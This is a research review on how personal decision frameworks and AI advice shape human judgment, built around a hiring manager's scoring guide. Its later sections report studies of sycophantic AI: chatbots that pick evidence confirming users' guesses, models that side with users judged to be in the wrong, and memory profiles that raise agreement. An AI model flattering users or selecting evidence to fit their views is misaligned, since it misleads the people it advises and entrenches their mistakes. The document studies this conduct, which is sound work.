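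### Selective adherence in hiring

People may also accept advice that fits their beliefs and resist advice that doesn't, which researchers call selective adherence. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe an earlier study by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc that found no general automation bias. But participants in that study relied more on an algorithm's negative assessment when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

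Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach looked for the same effect in hiring. In their online experiment, 260 German-speaking participants reviewed eight applicants for each of two jobs. They could change the suitability score beside each name, which supposedly came from an algorithm. For half of the participants, the algorithm scored applicants with Turkish names 10% lower than equally qualified Germans and never put them among the finalists.

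Only 54 of the 130 people who saw the biased scores (about 41%) said afterwards that the algorithm had favored Germans. That overstates how many detected the bias, because 15 of the 130 who saw fair scores said the same. But people can correct a bias without naming it. Averaged over both jobs, participants who saw the biased scores narrowed the gap between Turkish applicants and matched German applicants by about 6 points. Those who saw fair scores also shifted them by nearly 2 points in the same direction, so the bias itself seems to have prompted a correction of about 4 points, less than half of what was needed.

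The evidence for selective adherence was thin. The researchers tested whether three measures of attitudes toward Turkish people correlated with how much participants changed the scores for each job. Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, and it was weak (0.16). With six tests, one such result could easily occur by chance. People with more negative feelings were somewhat less likely to report the bias, but those feelings explained only about 5% of the variation. Most participants had never worked in human resources, so professional recruiters might behave differently.

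If selective adherence is real, a framework made from the user's own judgments gives it the most opportunity to occur. An outside algorithm matches a recruiter's prejudices only by chance. The manager's framework deducts 6 points for a career break because she penalized career breaks herself, so she is the person least likely to find the score odd.

### Advice that claims to know the user

Grgić-Hlača, Bao, Logg, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and their colleagues did not test any aid that modeled the person using it, so applying their findings to a personal framework is an extrapolation. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues modeled their aid's errors on those of people in general. Bao and colleagues compared each participant with an algorithm whose tendency to explore they had fixed in advance.

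*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Chan, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to testing this. The researchers told participants what an AI had supposedly learned about their moral values, but the statement was random. Participants then chose between two kidney patients in each of several pairs, one with a longer life expectancy and the other with more dependent children.

In the first study, 91 people made ten choices, read a statement such as "you care a lot about the life expectancy of the patients", and made the same ten choices again. The statement had no detectable effect. Chan and colleagues suspected that people had already settled on a rule by the time they read it. In the second study, 322 people filled out a questionnaire on which an AI could plausibly have based the statement, then read the statement before making any choices. People whom the "AI" described as caring more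 about life expectancy chose the longer-lived patient 56% of the time, compared with 45% for people who received no description. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Telling people that they cared more about dependents had no clear effect.

The third study, with 369 people, compared sources. The description in favor of life expectancy raised the share of choices favoring it from 40% to 60% when it came from "expert psychologists", but only to 45% when it came from an AI, an increase that could be due to chance. So in 2020, people gave rather little weight to being told "an AI has analyzed you". People who now talk to assistants every day might give it more.

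These studies probably understate how much a real framework could influence someone. A random statement is often obviously wrong, and participants who rejected theirs tended to choose against it. The manager's scoring guide is mostly right about her, so its mistakes are harder to spot. Its verdict on a particular applicant is also harder to dismiss than a general remark about her values. But Chan and colleagues' first study suggests that people who have already formed a rule resist false descriptions of it, so the manager, who has been hiring for years, may resist them too.

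### Why agreement from one's own framework is weak confirmation

So far this section has covered what people do when advice contradicts them, but advice from a framework built on their own judgments will usually agree with them. That agreement feels like a second opinion, but how much it should raise their confidence depends on whether the framework tends to be wrong in the same cases they are.

Suppose two estimates each have random errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average is

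$$\text{Var}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}{2}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2+\sigma^2+2\rho\sigma^2}{4} = \frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

If the errors in two estimates are uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$), averaging the estimates halves the variance. If $\rho$ is 0.9, 95% of the variance remains, so the two estimates are worth about 1.05 independent ones. Adding more estimates with the same correlation hardly helps, since averaging ten still leaves 91% of the variance and no number of them can bring it below 90%.

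A bias that both estimates share doesn't shrink at all, because the average of two scores that are 6 points too low is also 6 points too low. For applicants with career breaks, averaging the manager's score with a second one that is just as noisy would change her mean squared error as follows:

| Second opinion | Error from bias | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 64 | 100 |
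| A colleague with no career-break penalty and unrelated noise | 9 | 32 | 41 |
| A colleague with the same penalty and unrelated noise | 36 | 32 | 68 |
| An advisor with the same penalty and noise correlated at 0.9 | 36 | 61 | 97 |

The framework doesn't match any of these rows exactly. Its formula isn't affected by mood, so averaging its score with hers would cut the error from noise to 16 and the total to 52. All of that improvement comes from reducing noise, and the other 36 remains. But the formula uses her own interview marks, so errors in those marks affect both scores. The more of her error comes from the marks, the closer her case is to the last row.

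The same goes for how confident she should be when the two agree. In the example with random pairs of applicants, she and her formula put 77% of pairs in the same order, and they are right on 71% of those. The formula alone is right 69% of the time, so her agreement adds only 2 points. If she had an advisor who was as accurate as the formula but whose mistakes were unrelated to hers, they would be right on 80% of the pairs they agreed on.

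For some applicants, a match between her judgment and the framework's is no evidence that either is right. Whenever the two match for the applicant who deserves 74 and has a career break, both are wrong.

People nevertheless seem to treat a model's agreement with them as evidence that it is reliable. In three experiments reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin found that when people had little information about a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them on cases they felt sure about. A framework fitted to the manager's past decisions will usually agree with her on such cases, because they are the ones it reproduces best. She may then trust it on borderline applicants too, where it has been tested least.

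In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) varied how often an algorithm agreed with participants on hard cases. The 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested, and saw the algorithm's prediction only after making their own. The researchers switched between two equally accurate models that disagreed on the hard cases, so that the algorithm agreed with a participant on one, five or nine of ten such cases.

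When the algorithm agreed with people more often, they became more confident in their own predictions but didn't clearly rely on the algorithm more. Raising agreement from one case in ten to five raised their confidence by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and raising it from five to nine seemed to add a little more. The researchers had manufactured this agreement, and participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases.

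The extra confidence appeared only among participants who never learned what had happened to the defendants. Agreement had no detectable effect on the confidence of those who were told after each case. The manager, like the first group, never learns the outcome for anyone she rejects.

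## What people learn from seeing their own reasoning written out

The manager may never find out how the applicants she rejected would have done, but she can read her own framework. If it deducts 6 points for career breaks, she might recognize a habit she dislikes and drop it. Experiments on bias suggest that people can do this under some conditions. But decades of research on feedback suggest that reading her own weights won't make her a more accurate judge of applicants in general.

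### People's own ratings, shown as an algorithm's

*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) reports nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants. Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* describes the first experiment. Participants read fictional Airbnb listings, each with a star rating and a host's name, and rated how likely they were to rent each one. Some hosts had distinctively African American names and others distinctively white ones. The researchers then told participants how a host's race can bias such ratings, showed them a set of ratings, and asked them to judge, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that bias had influenced those ratings.

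One group of participants saw their own ratings, labeled as their own. Two other groups saw their own ratings labeled as an algorithm's or as another person's. A fourth group saw the output of a real algorithm based on their preferences. Participants saw more bias in ratings they thought an algorithm had produced than in ratings labeled as their own, even when both were their own. They saw about as much bias in an algorithm's ratings as in another person's.

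The result was the same in other experiments, where participants rated drivers from photographs that revealed age, gender and attractiveness. Morewedge writes in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* that the gap also appeared among people who belonged to the disadvantaged group. It persisted when participants could earn a cash bonus for matching the judgment of bias made by someone else who had seen the same ratings.

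Identical ratings contain identical bias, so people either missed some of it in their own ratings or imagined some in the algorithm's. The bonus doesn't show which, because it rewarded agreement with another participant, who might have made the same mistake. In the final experiment, participants could correct the ratings they had judged, and they were more likely to do so if the ratings were labeled as an algorithm's. Those ratings also ended up less biased, which suggests that at least some of the extra bias people saw was real.

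But the participants corrected existing ratings, which doesn't show that they would rate the next set more fairly. Similarly, the manager could delete the career-break penalty from her framework and keep applying it when she scores by hand.

They also knew which bias to look for. In the hiring experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, participants had to notice for themselves that the algorithm favored Germans, and fewer than half of those who saw the biased scores said so afterwards. If an assistant gives the manager a page of weights without pointing out the problem, she may well miss it.

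### The bias blind spot

In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross gave the name "bias blind spot" to the tendency to see how biases affect other people's judgments but not one's own. In 2015 Irene Scopelliti and colleagues asked more than 600 US residents how biased they were. Over 85% thought they were less biased than the average American, and only one person thought they were more biased. *Bias in bias recognition* describes how people also think prior beliefs and social stigmas sway others but not themselves. In the experiments by Celiktutan and colleagues, the people most prone to the blind spot were also the most likely to see more bias in the algorithm than in themselves.

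Morewedge proposes that people judge themselves and algorithms on different evidence. To check themselves for bias, they search their memory for biased thoughts. Someone who has invited only men to speak on a panel may recall no thoughts about gender and conclude that it played no part. But bias often works through associations that people can't observe in themselves, so not remembering a biased thought is weak evidence that there was no bias. An audience member can't see the organizer's thoughts and can judge only by the all-male panel. People judge algorithms in the same way, by their results.

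Self-protection probably contributes too. Participants thought race had influenced the algorithm more than it had influenced them, but saw no such difference for star ratings. That fits both explanations, because people will remember thinking about the stars and have no reason to be embarrassed about it.

The manager's memory would mislead her in the same way. If asked whether she marks people down for career breaks, she might remember worrying that one applicant's references were old and that another seemed out of practice. Each reason could be sincere. The pattern appears only across many applicants, and the regression reveals it.

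### When the assistant says "you"

A personal assistant would naturally tell her, "You take 6 points off for a career break." Addressing her as "you" probably weakens the mirror effect. In the closest test of that wording, people who saw their own ratings labeled as their own saw less bias than people who thought the ratings came from an algorithm.

Morewedge told Advanced Science News (*How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own*, 2024) that a summary of one's own decisions helps by revealing patterns, but that "self protective motives" still get in the way. A weight of −6 might be harder to explain away than a set of ratings from which participants had to work out the influence of race. This is a guess, because the experiments asked people to judge ratings, not weights.

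*Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) compares two kinds of advice from an AI system. Telling people that they were biased often failed to motivate them, because they were confident of their own fairness or disagreed with the system's idea of it. Guiding them to review their criteria and adjust them toward a fairness measure worked better. It made people less confident in their evaluations, though only 19 of 49 noticed a bias in particular criteria they had used.

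People may accept an unflattering picture of themselves more easily when less is at stake. Wasting time on videos, for example, is easier to admit than racial bias. For *Algorithmic Mirror* (2025), 14 people uploaded their YouTube histories, each with 20,000 to 40,000 videos, and explored a map of the interests the tool inferred. Nine found its categories and summaries accurate, and 12 said it helped them consider whether their viewing fitted their goals and interests. One thought they might cut down on "the junk", though they may not have followed through.

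The assistant could also truthfully describe a formula instead of the manager: "A formula fitted to your last 60 scores takes 6 points off for a career break." The mirror effect did appear with real algorithms trained on people's own ratings. But the manager can then blame the formula. Morewedge notes that people speak of "algorithmic bias" even when the algorithm learned the bias from them. She might have a point, because a penalty estimated from only a few applicants with career breaks is imprecise, and the assistant should tell her so.

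### Cognitive information and task information

Researchers who study feedback have mostly tested whether it makes people more accurate. They distinguish between two kinds of information. Cognitive information shows people the cues and weights they use, as in "You give the work sample twice the weight of the references." Task information shows them how the cues relate to the outcome, as in "Among people you hired, the work sample predicted performance three times as well as the references." A framework that an assistant has drawn from the manager's old scores contains only cognitive information.

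In 1989 William Balzer, Michael Doherty and Raymond O'Connor reviewed the experiments and concluded that the improvements appeared to come from task information. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues then tested the components separately in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (1992). They had 133 undergraduates predict how many games major league baseball teams would win. A week later, four of the five groups received feedback, and all the students made the predictions again. One group got task information, one cognitive information, one both, and one both plus information on how well their own judgments matched the task.

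All three groups that received task information made better predictions than the group without feedback, but students who received only cognitive information did not. Adding cognitive information to task information also seems to have contributed nothing, because students who got both did no better than those who got task information alone. Karelaia and Hogarth cite this experiment as evidence that task information works better in combination, but Balzer and colleagues found no such advantage. With about 27 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from cognitive information.

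The students' ratings of how understandable and helpful the feedback was didn't differ between groups, so the ratings were no guide to whether it improved their accuracy. If the manager tells the assistant that seeing her weights was illuminating, she may be right, but students gave similar ratings to feedback that didn't make them more accurate.

Karelaia and Hogarth looked at the same question across many learning experiments, which gave people an average of 103 trials. The table shows how much people improved on $G \cdot R_s$, the part of the lens model equation that combines how well a person's weights match the task with how consistently they apply them. Some tasks used more than one kind of feedback.

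| Feedback | Tasks | Level at the start | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Outcome feedback | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Cognitive information | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Task information | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

These averages overstate the benefit of task information, because the people who received it started lowest and had the most room to improve. When Karelaia and Hogarth used regressions to adjust for the starting level and features of the task, task information still added between 0.08 and 0.12, but cognitive information and outcome feedback had no detectable effect. When they repeated the analysis for accuracy itself, no kind of feedback had a reliable effect, which weakens the case for task information.

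For the manager, $G$ was 0.8 and $R_s$ was 0.75, so their product was 0.60. If task information raised the product to 0.70, her accuracy would rise from 0.42 to 0.49, and she would pick the better of two random applicants 66% of the time instead of 64%.

Learning from outcomes is hard because any single outcome is partly luck. If an applicant with an excellent work sample does badly once hired, the manager may decide that work samples are useless, when she has only seen an exception. Karelaia and Hogarth cite earlier studies in which outcome feedback helped people learn simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not complex and uncertain ones, where it may even have hindered learning.

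The failure of cognitive information is more surprising, since the manager would gain a lot by applying her existing weights consistently. Her formula does that, and its accuracy is 0.56. But knowing the weights doesn't enable her to apply them consistently in her head to the next 50 applicants. Most of the benefit of a model of the judge comes from letting it do the arithmetic, and she gets little of that benefit by reading it.

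### Knowing what a criterion should count for

The two lines of research disagree less than they seem to, because their participants knew different things. Suppose one of the baseball students learns that he gives a team's batting a weight of 40%. He can't tell whether that is too much unless he knows how batting relates to wins. Most of the people who rated Airbnb listings presumably believed that the host's race should count for nothing, and the researchers had just explained how race can affect such ratings. Once they saw its influence, they knew which way to correct it.

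A person's values can therefore partly substitute for task information. If the manager believes that nobody should lose points for raising a child, she can compare the −6 in her framework with the 0 she thinks it should be, without any performance data. But to know whether the work sample should be multiplied by 4 or by 3, she needs evidence of how people performed on the job.

Removing an unwanted criterion brings her decisions closer to her values. It also makes them more accurate if the criterion didn't predict anything. Her penalty didn't, so dropping it would make her scores more accurate even if she kept scoring by hand. Seeing her reasoning written out can't help with a cue that is missing from the framework, such as whether an applicant wrote the timed work sample in a second language.

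### Comments on a person's own rationale

An assistant can also add to what the person wrote. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants for investors. The 21 participants, most of whom had experience with exchange-traded funds, managed a simulated portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old who wanted to spread the risk over about ten years. They chose from 31 funds, first alone and then once with each assistant, in random order.

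One assistant, RecommendAI, told participants which funds to add or remove when they pressed a button. The other, ExtendAI, had them write out the trades they planned and their reasons, then returned the text with its comments inserted in bold. These comments pointed out blind spots such as poor diversification. The researchers instructed ExtendAI not to recommend specific funds. Participants could consult each assistant only once.

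| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Average increase in countries covered | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Felt confident before seeing the result | 67% | 86% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |
| Found the assistant helpful | 81% | 71% |
| Got new insights from it | 52% | 67% |
| Preferred it | 10 people | 11 people |

Participants departed from their written plans in 23% of trades with ExtendAI, while 45% of trades with RecommendAI came directly from its suggestions. With ExtendAI, participants' confidence beforehand matched their satisfaction afterwards, so Reicherts and colleagues think people understood their risks better with it.

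This evidence is thin, since the study reports no significance tests and the gap in confidence amounts to four people. The difference in countries covered is tiny compared with the variation between participants (standard deviations of about 6 and 4), and RecommendAI did slightly better at spreading money across industries. The stronger findings are probably that writing a rationale doubled the time people needed and that experienced investors were evenly split on whether it was worth it.

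Besides reflecting people's reasoning back to them, ExtendAI also compared their plans with data on each fund's returns, volatility and holdings. One participant who had intended to buy only one of two biotech-related funds learned that they had different focuses and that holding both would diversify the portfolio. This feedback was closer to task information than to a reflection of the participant's own reasoning. Such feedback helped only people who shared the assistant's aim, however. Participants who were trying to profit from the latest market news tended to dismiss comments about diversification as too general.

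Several participants mainly found reassurance. One admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy", and another worried that such confirmation would make him overconfident. The people who gained most were still making up their minds when they asked for comments, while those who already had a detailed plan tended to keep it. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which looks back on the same experiment, concludes that support can come "too late", once people have settled on what to do. A manager who has approved her scoring guide and used it for a year is more settled in her approach than any of these investors were.

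### When giving reasons makes choices worse

Some of the investors found it hard to put their strategy into words, and some evidence suggests that trying to do so can distort a judgment. In 1991 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters for *Consumer Reports* had ranked far apart. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (an average correlation of 0.55), while those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed much less (0.11). In a second experiment, students who analyzed their reasons for choosing college courses were less likely to take the ones that former students had rated highly.

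Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people mention reasons that are plausible and easy to put into words, which may not be the ones that drove their reaction, and then adjust their opinion to match. Giving the account therefore changes the judgment, whereas in the gap between stated and inferred weights, the person describes their judgment wrongly but the judgment stays the same.

Agreement with experts is a debatable measure of whether someone has chosen the right jam. In a 1993 experiment, Wilson and colleagues instead asked people how satisfied they were with a poster they had chosen to take home. Those who had explained their preferences before choosing were less satisfied a few weeks later than those who had not. In 1999, Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine used a more objective measure and found that basketball fans predicted the results of real games less accurately after analyzing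 their reasons.

These studies are small and extend the idea to new tasks rather than repeating the jam experiment on a large scale, and the effect doesn't hold everywhere. In 2000, John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at predicting how much others would like advertisements but better at estimating unfamiliar quantities, where working through the steps helps. A bolder claim, that people choose better among complex options when distracted from thinking about them, failed to replicate in a 2015 study with 399 participants. The jam experiment doesn't show that people should avoid thinking about their reasons.

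Marking an interview is probably more like judging an advertisement, and combining the marks is probably more like making the estimates. If the assistant makes the manager justify her impression of an applicant before she marks him, she may talk herself into a mark that fits the reasons that are easiest to state, such as that he answered every question, and overlook a vaguer doubt that was correct. Letting her mark first and explain afterwards would be safer, but she would already have made up her mind, and the investors who had made up their minds got the least from the comments.

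## How repeated use can reinforce a person's beliefs

The investors consulted each assistant only once. The hiring manager might use hers for years, and its advice could gradually change her judgments, which it learns from. Repeated use could strengthen her beliefs in three ways. In amplification, a system learns a small bias from people, exaggerates it and passes it back to them. In selection, an assistant picks evidence that fits what the user already thinks. In refitting, an assistant updates its framework using decisions that the framework has already influenced. Researchers have tested amplification and selection on people, but the closest evidence on refitting comes from tests of AI agents with simulated users.

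### Amplification of a small bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants. In one of them, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of 300 new sets as more sad.

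The exaggeration came from noise in people's answers, which were right only 63% of the time. When the researchers trained the network on correct answers, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias. When they switched some of the correct answers to create a 3-point lean toward "more sad", the network reproduced the 3-point lean. But when they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it called every set more sad. A system that must pick one of two labels is right most often if it always picks the more likely one. If the labels are unrelated to the faces and 53% of them are "more sad", always giving that answer is right 53% of the time, while giving it at random 53% of the time is right only about 50% of the time.

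Another 50 people then judged 300 sets each and saw the network's answer after giving their own. When the two differed, they changed their answer 33% of the time. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" also rose, from 49.9% before they worked with the network to 50.7% in the first block of trials with it and 61.4% in the last.

Other groups saw answers from people instead of the network, or saw answers with a false label:

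| Whose answers participants saw | Whose they thought they were | Changed their answer after a disagreement | First answers that were "more sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's | An AI's | 33% | 61.4% in the last block |
| The network's | A person's | 17% | 55.3% in the last block |
| Other people's | An AI's | 32% | 54.6% in the last block |
| Other people's | A person's | 11% | 51.5% on average, with no clear drift |

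People therefore shifted most when the answers were strongly biased and they believed an AI had produced them. But the experiment covers only one cycle. Different people provided the original answers and the final ones, and nobody retrained the network on the final answers to see whether its bias would grow again.

A formula fitted to the manager's scores would not exaggerate her bias in the same way, because it predicts an average score instead of picking the more likely of two labels. Noise in her scores makes the estimated career-break penalty less precise but not larger on average. The exaggeration can return when someone turns the score into a decision, because the framework then always rejects some applicants with career breaks whom she would reject only 60% of the time. An assistant that reported only "hire" or "reject" would show her a much stronger pattern than her own decisions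 contain. Similarly, if 53% of specialists would operate on a baby, a system that reports "operate" instead of "53%" hides how divided they are.

### Accurate algorithms and unnoticed influence

People also learned from accurate algorithms. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were going left to right. They worked in turn with an algorithm that was always correct, one that gave estimates about 25 points too high, and one that was right on average but noisy. Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they couldn't copy it.

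With the biased algorithm, participants' own estimates became about 2 points more biased. With the accurate one, their typical error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Glickman and Sharot found the two changes equally large when measured on a common scale. In follow-up studies where 50 people worked with only one of these algorithms for longer, the bias grew to 5 points and the improvement in accuracy grew to 3.6.

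Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them most and that the biased one had influenced them no more than the noisy one. In fact, the biased algorithm had as large an effect as the accurate one. If the manager's standards drifted in this way, asking her whether the assistant had changed them might not reveal it.

The size of the drift varied a lot between tasks. People picked up about three quarters of the network's bias in the face task but only 8% of the algorithm's bias in the dot task, or 20% with longer exposure. Glickman and Sharot do not establish how long these changes last after people stop using the system.

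Even brief exposure to biased output can shift people's judgments. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants then looked at three of these images for 1.5 seconds at a time. When asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, they picked a white man 32% of the time before seeing the images and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

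### Why selected evidence can mislead a rational user

Selective evidence can mislead someone even if every piece of it is true. Choosing evidence to fit a user's beliefs is one form of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers a user who updates their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule but doesn't know that the assistant is choosing evidence this way.

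The user has seen some initial data $d_0$ and gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability $p(h \mid d_0)$. They pick a hypothesis $h^*$ according to these probabilities and tell the assistant. An unbiased assistant would ignore $h^*$ and show an example $d_1$ drawn from the world as it is. With enough examples, the user would settle on the hypothesis that best fits the world. A sycophantic assistant instead draws the example as if $h^*$ were true. The user's average belief after seeing it is

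$$\mathbb{E}[p(h \mid d_0,d_1)] = \sum_{d_1} \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)} \sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0) = p(h \mid d_0).$$

The fraction is Bayes' rule. The sum to its right is the chance that the assistant shows this example, which equals the fraction's denominator, so the two cancel. The remaining terms add up to the probability the user started with, so the average belief across many users doesn't move toward the truth.

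Each user still becomes more certain. Suppose the manager thinks that either 60% or 30% of people returning from a career break struggle in their first year, and she is 60% sure that the higher figure is right. She mentions the higher figure, and the assistant finds 20 real cases in which 12 people struggled. Under Bayes' rule, her confidence rises to about 99%. If 100 managers started with her beliefs and asked the same kind of assistant, about 60 would become nearly certain of the higher figure and 40 of the lower one, regardless of which was true.

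This can happen without wishful thinking if she mistakenly assumes that the assistant chose the cases without regard to her view. A user who knew how it chose them would learn nothing from them and stay at 60%.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction with 557 people, using a version of a task the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. They stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence that followed the rule, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all.

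Many people start with a guess that is too narrow, such as "increases by 2". The sequence 8, 10, 12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so it seems to confirm the guess. The sequence 2, 8, 14 also follows the real rule but rules the guess out. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
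| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (default behavior) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A chatbot given no instruction about which sequences to choose had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Praise alone doesn't seem to have been the problem, because 11.8% of participants found the rule when the researchers told the chatbot to be enthusiastic and make them feel intelligent. Confidence was a poor sign of progress. The group most likely to find the rule lost the most confidence, presumably because many of its members saw their guesses fail.

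The difference between the default chatbot and random sequences is large, but other comparisons are less certain. Sequences that fit people's guesses did not lead to significantly fewer discoveries than sequences that contradicted them. People in the random group were also more likely to leave without giving a final confidence rating (16%, against 2% in the confirming group), which could distort the comparison of confidence between those groups. The manager's beliefs about career breaks are older and matter more to her than a guess about three numbers, so they might be harder to shift in either direction.

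### Sycophantic advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied beliefs that people care about more. They first gave 11 language models 11,587 prompts, including requests for advice and descriptions of harmful acts. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts.

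Three experiments with 2,405 participants tested the effects of affirming replies. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. Those who talked to the affirming version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined disputes, where people who read affirming replies rated themselves 43% and 62% more in the right and were 21% and 28% less willing to repair the relationship.

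Participants also trusted the affirming replies more, rated them as better and were 13% more likely to say they would return. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them like it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgment. The effect was stronger for people who thought the advisor was objective. That could be a problem for a personal framework, because a score calculated from explicit weights looks objective even when the weights are the user's own.

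These experiments compared an affirming AI with a critical one. They had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, and they didn't include a group that received no advice. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the affirming AI making people surer of themselves and how much came from the critical one making them less sure.

### When sycophantic advice brings people closer together

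*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group without advice, and its results suggest the opposite. The 1,500 participants each completed 10 of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting stock prices or sharing money with a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or went straight to their decision.

The AI was clearly sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet people on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had not used the AI. If it had reinforced their leanings, they should have moved further apart. The two sides came closer together in 10 of the 30 tasks and moved further apart in only one. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82% expected the AI to drive people apart.

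A second version of the AI, instructed to be more sycophantic, brought participants less close together than the first but still didn't push them further apart than no AI. Sycophancy had the expected effect, but other parts of the conversation outweighed it. Participants moved closer together when the AI stated more facts and raised more opposing arguments. On tasks with a correct answer, the AI also made them slightly more accurate.

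Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, unlike the user in Batista and Griffiths's analysis. If an assistant always finds five reasons to support the manager, she may learn something when it finds only one. People who used AI at least weekly moved away from their initial leanings more than others did, which fits this idea. But participants in the number game had little reason to suspect that the chatbot was choosing sequences to fit their guesses.

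This is good evidence against the claim that sycophantic advice generally makes people more extreme, but it gives less reason to think a personal framework won't have that effect. The AI helped by raising facts and arguments that participants hadn't considered, but a score based on the manager's old judgments contains few of either. Each participant also made ten unrelated decisions, so the study can't show what happens when someone returns to the same question for months.

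*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares four AI personas and finds that participants' confidence also rose, by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between personas. But confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with an objective persona, compared with 3.6% for the model's usual behavior. Rising confidence may therefore be a normal result of talking something through with an AI, and a better warning sign may be that the manager's confidence never falls.

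The studies disagree about whether people want more sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the affirming AI to the critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results can be true if ordinary models already flatter people about as much as they like. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which includes a three-week study, also finds that most participants chose sycophantic AI over more balanced versions. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not for the quality of its advice. People who discussed personal dilemmas with it became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. If this led the manager to stop asking colleagues about difficult applicants, she would no longer hear from the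 people most likely to disagree with her.

### What stored memories add

An assistant that remembers a user has more of the user's views to agree with. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten conflicts based on Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile that a model had extracted from that history. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person had done anything wrong.

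| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

For three of the models in Jain and colleagues' study, a profile summarizing the user had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may have caused part of the effect. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) finds the same pattern in a test where simulated users hold misconceptions. Models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that read the old chats, and extracting the memories accounted for much of the increase. A summary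 may leave out the doubts and context that surrounded a remark.

The models became more agreeable even without information about the user. Unrelated conversations about factual questions and writing tasks raised Llama 4 Scout's rate of agreement by 15 points and Gemini's by 9. But when Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies, their explanations moved closer to a student's political views only if the model could infer those views from the conversations.

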